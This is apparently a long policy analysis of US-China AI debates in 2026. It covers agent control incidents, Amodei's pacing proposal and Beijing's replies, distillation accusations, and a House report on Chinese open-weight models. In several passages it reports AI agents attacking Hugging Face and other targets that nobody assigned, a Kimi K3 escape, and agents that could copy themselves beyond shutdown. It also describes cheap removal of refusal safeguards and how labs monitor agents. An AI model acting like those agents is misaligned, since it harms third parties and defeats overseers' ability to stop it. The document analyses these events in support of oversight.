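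Li was still right that companies "have not always been forthcoming". Irregular says it notified the relevant companies in late July, yet Google confirmed its incidents only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Mann's account of Meta's incident relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI learned of its own agents' intrusion only after Hugging Face announced it.

The weakest part of the argument is that it applies only to America. Chinese developers also compete for customers and investment, and a company that is behind has an extra reason to cut corners. Even a defender of DeepSeek attributed its models' weak resistance to jailbreaking to low spending on safety training, which is a Chinese example of Li's second step. None of the three September articles mentions Kimi K3's escape, though all of them came out after it, and none of the four articles quotes a Chinese researcher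 criticising a Chinese company.

American and Chinese accident counts are hard to compare. The public knows about most of the American incidents from company statements and an inquisitive press, and about Kimi K3 because an American firm was testing the model. Similar accidents inside Chinese companies might never become public, so a shorter Chinese list is poor evidence that those companies are more careful.

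The Xinhua commentator has a good reason for asking the leader to act first. More capable agents can break into more places, and American companies have most of the top agents, so a government that wanted to reduce the danger quickly would start with those companies. But OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If American companies paused for long, the most dangerous agent might be running elsewhere, under whatever monitoring its developer had chosen to pay for.

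President Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the American lead. After OpenAI's September pause, according to Condon, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that those who wanted it to slow down were trying to stop its progress because it was far ahead of China. Neither he nor the Xinhua commentator proposed a way for both countries to slow down together.

Chinese academics have been more interested in that possibility. In June 2026, 肖, 孙 and colleagues (2026) described AI safety as a subject for cooperation that the two countries should not neglect, in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI Development, Applications and Governance in China and the United States"). They work at Tsinghua University, which has held regular unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019. Their collection predates the Hugging Face intrusion, so it cannot show whom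 they would have blamed for it.

### Washington's guidance on control incidents

In October 2026, after the summer's accidents, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Their definition of an "SI control incident" applies to agents from any country, including American ones.

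The advice closely matches what went wrong at OpenAI. The agencies say companies should restrict agents' access to the internet, limit communication between them to intended channels, and expect them to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Companies should also be able to shut an agent down quickly. The agencies define a "near-miss" as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of becoming one. The messages that OpenAI's staff saw in May would have been at least a near-miss. The agencies' concerns extend beyond hacking to agents making unauthorised payments and operating physical equipment.

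In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called this the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. He also reported that many researchers at the companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, because there is too much activity for people to read. The agencies advise against depending on AI alone to test such controls, and want company leaders involved in any decision to restart a project after an incident.

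Li had asked for much of this in *China Daily* a few weeks earlier. Like Li, the agencies recommend independent auditors, restricted permissions, notice to the government and public reporting. But Li wanted governments to require such measures, whereas the ten American practices are voluntary. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns of similar escapes, is not binding either.

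## Beijing's reply to the Anthropic chief executive's call to slow down

The Hugging Face intrusion also alarmed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival American company Anthropic. On 12 September 2026, he published an essay arguing that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI models' capabilities and asking Washington to hold China back. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but neither the American nor the Chinese government did.

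### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI, as one of two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

Amodei's other reason was the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Associated Press reported this as a prediction, but Amodei presented it as a worry.

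He wrote that every leading company, not just OpenAI, should act as if the Hugging Face intrusion had happened to it, and he acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere.

By "pacing" he did not mean a halt to training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

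1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

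### Restricting China and needing its help

Amodei wrote that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He argued that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He added that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

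The claim about alignment risks is clearly an accusation of recklessness, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Amodei had just described American agents attacking another company and admitted to incidents at his own, so "carefully preventing" overstates the care taken. The military claim doesn't depend on Chinese carelessness, since a well-controlled Chinese drone would worry the Pentagon more than an unreliable one.

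Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, objected that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes that Chinese systems will obey the Chinese state. The objection is fair when applied to Amodei's point about drones, but Amodei begins the same sentence by saying that Chinese projects will run alignment risks, so he does not assume that their systems will always obey. Bauschard is more persuasive when he asks what a "lead" means, since one country could have the best model while the other has more factories and robots using AI.

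To protect the American lead, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling, Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad and distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already urged tighter export controls in July because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

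Yet Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He reconciled this with the restrictions by arguing that the American lead gives democracies time to slow down, but that Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow by more than that lead.

In May, CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be eight months behind American models. If American companies have that lead, they could spend almost eight months on extra safety work and still be ahead. If chip restrictions stretched the lead to 18 months, they could spend almost 18. Slowing down for longer would take an agreement with Beijing. The restrictions would also delay Chinese developers in getting very dangerous models, which is a safety benefit if those developers are as careless as Amodei thinks.

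This is coherent, but the timing is a problem. Amodei said the restrictions could widen America's lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years", whereas he feared a dangerous swarm within a year. During that year, American companies would have to rely on their existing lead, which was probably shorter than the year or two he wanted, or get China's help. China is less likely to help a country that has just announced a plan to hold it back.

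Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The United States combined similar policies during the Cold War, when it kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons with it. But those limits applied to both countries, and Moscow could see what it got in return. It is less clear what Amodei was offering Beijing beyond a lower risk of catastrophe.

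A larger American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it succeeded.

### The ministries' replies

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He did not say which of Amodei's fears he considered exaggerated.

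The ministry gave a more substantive answer the next day and accepted the need to prevent loss of control. This was not much of a reversal, because Chinese officials were already warning about that risk. Version 3.0 of China's safety framework, which warns about loss of control, had come out on the same day as Guo's remarks, and state security minister Chen Yixin's essay on AI risks had appeared the day before. Guo's complaint about fearmongering therefore makes more sense as an objection to how Amodei had described China.

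On 9 September, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing technological hegemony, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows. It was answering a warning from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. Some accounts present the remark as a reply to Amodei. Stan reported that the ministry had called his essay further proof of the American pursuit of hegemony, but the essay came out three days after the ministry spoke.

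The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. In the full Chinese text, it also accused Washington of tying the interests of particular companies to national security, and complained that some unnamed American AI companies put sweeping geographical restrictions in their user agreements. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. But it also said the two countries should deal with AI's risks responsibly, and offered "constructive and professional" talks.

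The statement is more useful than a reply to Amodei would have been, because it shows what Beijing thought of one of his main proposals before he made it. It also shows that Beijing was willing to discuss AI risks with Washington during a quarrel over restrictions.

### *Global Times* on Amodei's motives

The harshest replies came from *Global Times*, which has much less authority than either ministry. In an editorial on 13 September, the paper said that the essay might look like a statement about global safety but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and amounted to a Cold War playbook for AI. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the editorial described the essay's true agenda as curbing China's AI development.

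The editorial was right about the provisions, since Amodei said openly that he wanted to slow China's progress. But the safety argument was not necessarily a disguise, because most of his plan would have burdened American companies, including his own.

In a longer news report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and asked three Chinese experts about it. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic faces growing competition from cheap Chinese open models and argued that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect the company's advantage.

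Liu Shaoshan, a robotics specialist who once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies gain from making AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide the fate of nations, he argued, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for competitors to enter the market.

Americans were making similar accusations. *Global Times* quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said Amodei was arguing for concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. But Karpf strongly agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

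The commercial motive explains some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Anthropic would clearly benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips and could not distil its models. It has a less obvious commercial reason to let outsiders watch its staff at work and report its accidents, though this might earn it a reputation for honesty. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both confirmed that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the motive has no bearing on whether that happened.

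*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a follow-up in *Global Times*, quoted a telecoms expert, Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would actually slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Anthropic has at least carried out the easiest part of the plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also called for legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. But embedding evaluators does not in itself slow development, so Ma's prediction could still prove right.

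### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

President Trump responded the day after the essay appeared. He played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, said the United States was ahead of China, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins", ABC News reports.

Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted AI laboratories to be accountable for what they create, but he too stressed staying ahead of China. Qi took both men's remarks from Reuters.

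Johnson rejected something Amodei had not proposed. Pacing, as Amodei defined it, lets training continue, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But Johnson's argument rested partly on Amodei's own premises. If a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and nobody can be sure how large the American lead is, a cautious politician may decide not to give up any of it. Amodei seems to have recognised the difficulty. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he also called his position on China "hawkish" in the interview.

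Both capitals rejected a slowdown and cited the other country, or its companies, as the reason. The argument in Washington was that China would take the lead. The Chinese party press argued that American companies wanted to preserve their own lead, and Xinhua's commentary of 19 September rejected a "global timeout" on the grounds that America should slow down first. Someone could accept either argument and still be very worried about losing control of AI, as long as they were more worried about the other country.

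The experts in Qi's article went further and said that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not were both trying to contain China. They are right that Amodei and Johnson both want to keep the American lead. But if speeding up and slowing down both count as containment, an American could propose little that these experts would accept as sincere.

The Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao put the problem more fairly, saying that calls for safety and calls for advantage had become hard to tell apart. Amodei made this harder by promising that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He probably meant to reassure Americans, but a reader in Beijing would have learned that Amodei did not expect his side to give anything up.

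### Chinese developers and Anthropic

Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond the party press. On 13 September, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal blog post that spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy.

Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model's calculations run efficiently on chips. He expects AI to match his work within six months or a year, and regrets it. He feels he has no choice but to join what he calls a cruel arms race, because if he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, other companies would build the same thing and end his career anyway. Johnson reasons about countries in nearly the same way.

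Liu imagined two futures. In one, which he called communism, AI raises everyone's standard of living. He compared the other to the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, with a few technology companies controlling most resources and only a tiny minority able to use the best AI. He asked readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. His solution was to supply the best AI to everyone, openly and cheaply, because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do it.

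Liu's fear is different from Amodei's. Liu worries about a few people at an American company having too much control over AI. Someone with that worry would see chip restrictions as part of the danger, because they help keep the best AI in a few hands, and would see open weights as the solution, whatever safety problems they have.

One post cannot show what most Chinese developers think, although its popularity suggests that others share Liu's view. Liu wrote it in response to the release of a new DeepSeek model, and the quoted passages don't mention the essay, so his distrust may well predate it. He also stopped describing the communist future because he feared censors would block the post, but he felt free to criticise Anthropic at length.

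The distrust matters because Anthropic publishes many of the warnings about AI behaviour that Chinese developers would need to take seriously. Zhang's subtitle mentions the boy who cried wolf, whose last warning was true even though the villagers had good reasons to ignore him.

### Would Beijing have refused anyway?

The main evidence that the restrictions discredited the warning is what the critics chose to attack. The *Global Times* editorial complained of "containment provisions", Xiang of a contradiction between cooperation and restriction, and Xiao of an attempt to hold back competitors. All three would have had much less to criticize in an essay that discussed only the embedded evaluators and the Hugging Face intrusion.

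But Beijing had strong reasons to refuse a slowdown, regardless of how Amodei asked for it. A freeze hurts the country that is behind more than the leader because it makes the gap permanent. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China would not accept a pacing agreement that left it permanently in second place. Chinese leaders had also made AI innovation their first priority, and the Commerce Ministry had rejected American action against distillation before Amodei wrote about it. Ma objected to the slowdown itself, which he saw as something companies ask for when staying ahead gets harder.

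Beijing would probably have rejected the slowdown anyway, but the restrictions made it easier to do so without discussing the merits. The restrictions do not seem to have discredited the underlying warning among Chinese officials, who were giving similar warnings in the same week. The warning may have lost more credibility with developers like Liu, who already saw Anthropic as a company trying to keep the best AI for itself.

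American export controls may have been a serious obstacle to cooperation even if Amodei's paragraphs about them changed little. If he had cut the China passages from his essay, the controls would still have existed, and Chinese readers would still have known that Anthropic supported them. The complaint in Xinhua's commentary that America has more computing power is partly about those controls.

To separate these explanations, researchers could show some Chinese AI developers the whole essay and others a version without the China passages, then ask both groups how likely they think loss of control is and whether they would support a slowdown. If the answers were the same, that would suggest the passages did little harm. To test whether Anthropic's name was the problem, they could attribute the same text to a Chinese scientist.

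A survey would not show what the leadership thinks, but older records might help. The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause but not for chip restrictions. If Chinese officials were equally dismissive of the letter, it would suggest they object to slowing down in general, though Chinese developers were further behind then and had even more to lose from a freeze.

The strongest test of whether export controls stand in the way of an agreement would be for Washington to offer to relax some of them in return for limits that both countries could verify. The controls were probably the obstacle if Beijing accepted, and probably not if it still refused. Salib suggested using the threat of throttling China's AI development to obtain a mutual agreement, which would require Washington to hold back if Beijing agreed. Amodei's November essay instead calls for coordination with China while "holding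 the line on export controls".

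## The House committees' case against Chinese open-weight models

Export controls do nothing about Chinese models that American companies have already downloaded. Two House committees, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), investigated these models for seven months and published their findings as *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November 2026. Both committees have Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The report draws on documents from three companies, classified briefings, and closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics.

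The chairmen begin, "The United States has seen this movie before." A House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The headline of the press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is blunter and accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

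### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

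DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that cost at least $5,000 each to run. It said that replacing one of them, which is built into a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. The comparison with Huawei is poor because removing Qwen doesn't require physical work on cell towers, and a downloaded copy keeps working even if Alibaba changes the terms for its next model.

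Anysphere's case is better evidence for the chairmen's argument. The company, which makes the Cursor coding platform, sells a model called Composer 2 under its own name but built it on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the base model. Until then, a customer who wanted to avoid Chinese AI would have had no way of knowing. The chairmen are right that an open-weight model is harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower, because people can adapt it, rename it and pass it on.

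The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that, as a broader measure, the committees cite Chinese models' 41% share of downloads over the past year from the leading site for open models. Downloads measure use only roughly, because one copy may serve millions of customers while another never runs.

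### Five findings and twelve recommendations

The committees reached five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and America has no competitive open alternative.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply training data.
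4. Beijing promotes open release to make other countries dependent, and developers have begun to seek payment.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

Most of this is about commerce. The chairmen had conceded part of it in July, when they wrote to DoorDash that Chinese models can offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The safety charge combines the findings on copying and on growing risk. The charge is that Chinese developers copy dangerous capabilities from American models and publish them, and that anyone can then cheaply remove the safeguards.

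The twelve recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to test these models systematically.

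### Where the copying charge comes from

American companies made the detailed accusations first. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that on 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the Select Committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work and using new methods to evade OpenAI's defences. *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, published by The News, reported that OpenAI linked some of the activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees.

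Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for about 150,000, or less than 1%. Anthropic said that account metadata led it to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This would be strong evidence of who was responsible, but outsiders cannot check it without the metadata.

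The White House adopted the charge on 23 April, when Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale copying, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Defense One (2026) noted that he named no companies. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. By the end of the month, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and its partner had written to Airbnb about "large-scale theft".

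The US government's fullest public account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI that the House committees relied on heavily. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker charge than saying the Chinese government ordered the campaigns.

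Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek copied from a list of American models to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. Most of the listed models did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give.

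The committees also list gpt-oss among the models that Moonshot used, although OpenAI lets anyone download it for free. They say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 five weeks later, on 16 July. Copying during those weeks could have improved K3 late in its training but could hardly have been the basis for the model.

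None of this disproves the copying. Two American companies reported it independently, and the fake accounts are hard to explain innocently. But the agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of Chinese AI development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows how much the Chinese companies wanted the data, but measuring how much it helped would require comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it.

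In their finding on copying, the House committees also cite a *Forbes* report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. The laboratories pay for this data, so Congress could regulate the sales without proving theft. Lichtenberg (2026) described the wider dispute as one about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

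### Whether copying loses the safeguards

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the originals. This is plausible. Training a model on a million of Claude's coding answers will make it better at coding, but few of those answers are refusals, so the model will learn little about when to refuse unless the developer teaches it that separately.

Kratsios went further in his memo, writing that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to ASIS International. But a developer that never copied the original model's refusals has not stripped anything. The safety of its model depends on what the developer did next, and Anthropic reports no test of that.

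The House committees' own evidence suggests that at least one accused company did a fair amount of safety work. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model refused roughly 95% of harmful requests before someone modified it and between 3% and 6% afterward. The modification cost an estimated $4,400. The chairmen rightly use this to show how cheaply people can remove safeguards. But it also shows that copying had not left the model without safeguards, since a company on the agencies' list of distillers had published a model that usually refused harmful requests.

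A criminal group can easily afford $4,400. At that price, a determined attacker can get nearly the same thing from a careful developer as from a careless one, so what matters is whether developers publish the weights of a very capable model at all.

One of the agencies' proposed defences could create a safety problem. They advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the copied data is worth less. This might protect the companies' investment, but if it works, Chinese developers will train capable models on secretly degraded data. That would be no great danger if it only made the models less useful, but if it made them behave unpredictably, they would be dangerous to China and to other countries.

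### Zhipu and Claude Mythos Preview

The chairmen claim that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. They attribute the claim to a September 2026 report by "an American frontier AI developer" that the foreword does not name. Five months before that report, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

This would be a large jump, since Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in July. The unnamed developer presumably competes with Zhipu, which is a reason to treat the result with caution but not to dismiss it. The chairmen add that NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. That only partly supports their case, because NIST was comparing it with other open models, not with Mythos.

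The committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. But by their own figures, Zhipu matched an American model after about five months, which is within the British AI Security Institute's earlier estimate of the lag in hacking. Their conclusion therefore departs less from earlier evidence than it seems to.

Anthropic kept a dangerous model from the public, but within half a year anyone could download a similar one. If that pattern continues, withholding a model gives defenders little more than a few months to fix their software.

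### The South Korean banks

The chairmen present South Korea as an early warning. Over several days in late September and early October, someone broke into some of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for penetration testing (breaking into systems to find their weaknesses) and ran it on a DeepSeek model.

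If those reports are right, the harm was real and involved a Chinese model, but it was still misuse, since the attacker was directing the AI. Attackers have misused closed American models too. Daniel Remler of the think tank CNAS describes a likely Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's system for an almost fully automated campaign. Anthropic could monitor its servers and cut the attacker off, whereas DeepSeek could do nothing about a private copy of its model. OpenAI could not have stopped the attacker in South Korea either if the attacker had chosen its open model, gpt-oss. Blaming China in particular for the breaches would require showing that the attacker could not have managed with another open model.

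### Risks of openness and risks from China

Several of the dangers that worry the committees, including the easy removal of safeguards, come with any open-weight model. The committees' first remedy is an American open-weight model good enough to replace the Chinese ones. That would help with dependence on China and political slant, but it wouldn't make safeguards harder to remove, and it could make matters worse if the American model were better at hacking than Zhipu's. Congress was already moving in this direction, advancing a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

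Other risks do depend on where a model comes from. Chinese rules push developers to build the Party's line into their models, and CAISI has found it in the weights themselves. The House committees also cite research showing that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive topic. The security company CrowdStrike found that such topics made DeepSeek's R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws. This could easily be an accident of training, but either way it would be a problem for a Uyghur charity using R1 to build its website, and less clearly one for Airbnb.

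Chinese law adds another risk. Since 2021, it has required Chinese companies to report security flaws to the government before disclosing them publicly. Chinese intelligence could therefore learn of a weakness in a model before its American users do, even if those users run the model on servers in the United States.

The committees' military evidence is weaker. They found a tender for a Chinese army cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and another military project that called for models from four Chinese developers. They point out that American companies use some of the same model families. But anyone can download these models, so the Chinese military's interest in a model family isn't evidence about whether Airbnb's copy of Qwen is safe, just as the Pentagon's use of Claude isn't evidence about whether a travel agency can use it safely.

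### "Red Lines"

Remler (2026), a former State Department adviser, had made many of the same arguments in June. In *Red Lines*, he argued that the most significant risks from Chinese AI come from China's political system. He is more systematic than the committees, sorting the risks by whether the Party uses AI directly or benefits from its spread, and by whether they involve physical force, information or the economy.

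He also objects to measuring danger by how many months China is behind, because a Chinese model that can run a cyberattack on its own is a threat even if an American model is better at it. The objection is sensible, and it applies to much of the American debate, including the House chairmen's point about six months. He proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, but in the same month the administration reportedly told its testers to stop publishing.

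Remler gives the best evidence in either document that Chinese developers are careless. On a test of harmful biology questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's Hunyuan models fell from 98% to 6% between releases as developers moved to models that reason at length. ByteDance's fell from 96% to 7%, and MiniMax's from 34% to less than 1%. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks showed the drop. A developer that checked each new model before release would have noticed a fall of 90 points, so this is a failure of the companies' testing and is unrelated to whether the weights are open. Remler also reports that some later models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, refused most such questions.

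Other claims are less careful. He writes that Chinese models become more aligned with Party ideology with each new version, citing a rise in DeepSeek's Chinese-language score from 9.3% for R1 to 25.7% for R1-0528. But DeepSeek's later V3.1 scored only about 12% in the same CAISI evaluation. He also complains that Western researchers have exaggerated the risks of American AI while failing to scrutinize China, but a month later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

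He also dismisses Chinese safety policy too quickly, calling it an instrument of political control and not "safety in the Western sense". As evidence, he quotes passages on social order and supply chains from version 2.0 of China's safety framework. But that version also covered loss of control, and version 3.0 goes much further.

### The Chinese replies

The six companies do not appear to have answered the September advisory publicly, but China's Commerce Ministry replied for them, charging that American firms distil Chinese models too. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an August editorial, had already made that charge in its headline. The comparison is fair only if the American firms also used fake accounts or broke the developers' terms. Anysphere built on weights that Moonshot had chosen to publish, which is different.

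In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese experts said the House inquiry was politically driven, reflected a fear of losing technological hegemony, and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The point about costs is hard to dispute, since the committees themselves found that price drives adoption. A Fudan University analysis likewise treated the White House memo as a sign of unease about China's open-source models.

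Openness also has a safety benefit that the two sides tend to overlook as they trade accusations. Outsiders can test an open model without needing the developer's permission, as CAISI did when it measured the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models.

Xi Jinping has endorsed open release, telling the World AI Conference in July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). But his government may not allow it indefinitely. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) noted that observers had been predicting restrictions since early 2025, but open releases had continued. By the summer, the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reported signs of different rules for different models.

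The House chairmen already cite reports that Beijing might limit foreign access to its most advanced models as evidence that dependence on China will become harmful. That may be right for a company like DoorDash. But a responsible government might withhold the weights of a model that can build exploits by itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If Americans treat both open release and restriction as hostile acts, Beijing gets no credit for choosing the safer option.

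### Loss of control

The committees do not mention loss of control in the headings of their findings or recommendations. In their foreword, the chairmen stress dangers from people with hostile aims, such as a government seeking leverage or a criminal robbing a bank. They write approvingly that America is "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" and complain that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence to close the gap".

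Yet open weights matter a great deal for loss of control. OpenAI could stop its agents because they depended on computers it controlled. If an agent running on downloaded weights copied itself to other machines, its developer would have no way to shut it down. That would be a strong argument for caution about Kimi K3 and its successors, but it would apply equally to the American open models that the committees want to fund. The committees' bill of materials would help people responding to an incident, who need to know which model is involved.

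Remler gives "uncontrolled autonomous behavior" only a few lines. He writes that it may not be unique to Chinese systems, leaves it mostly to other researchers, and calls those who favour cooperating with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety. He is free to limit his study to risks that come from Party rule, but because he leaves out the main risk that both countries share, he cannot use the study to show that the most significant risks come from China's political system.

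## What independent tests show about developers in both countries

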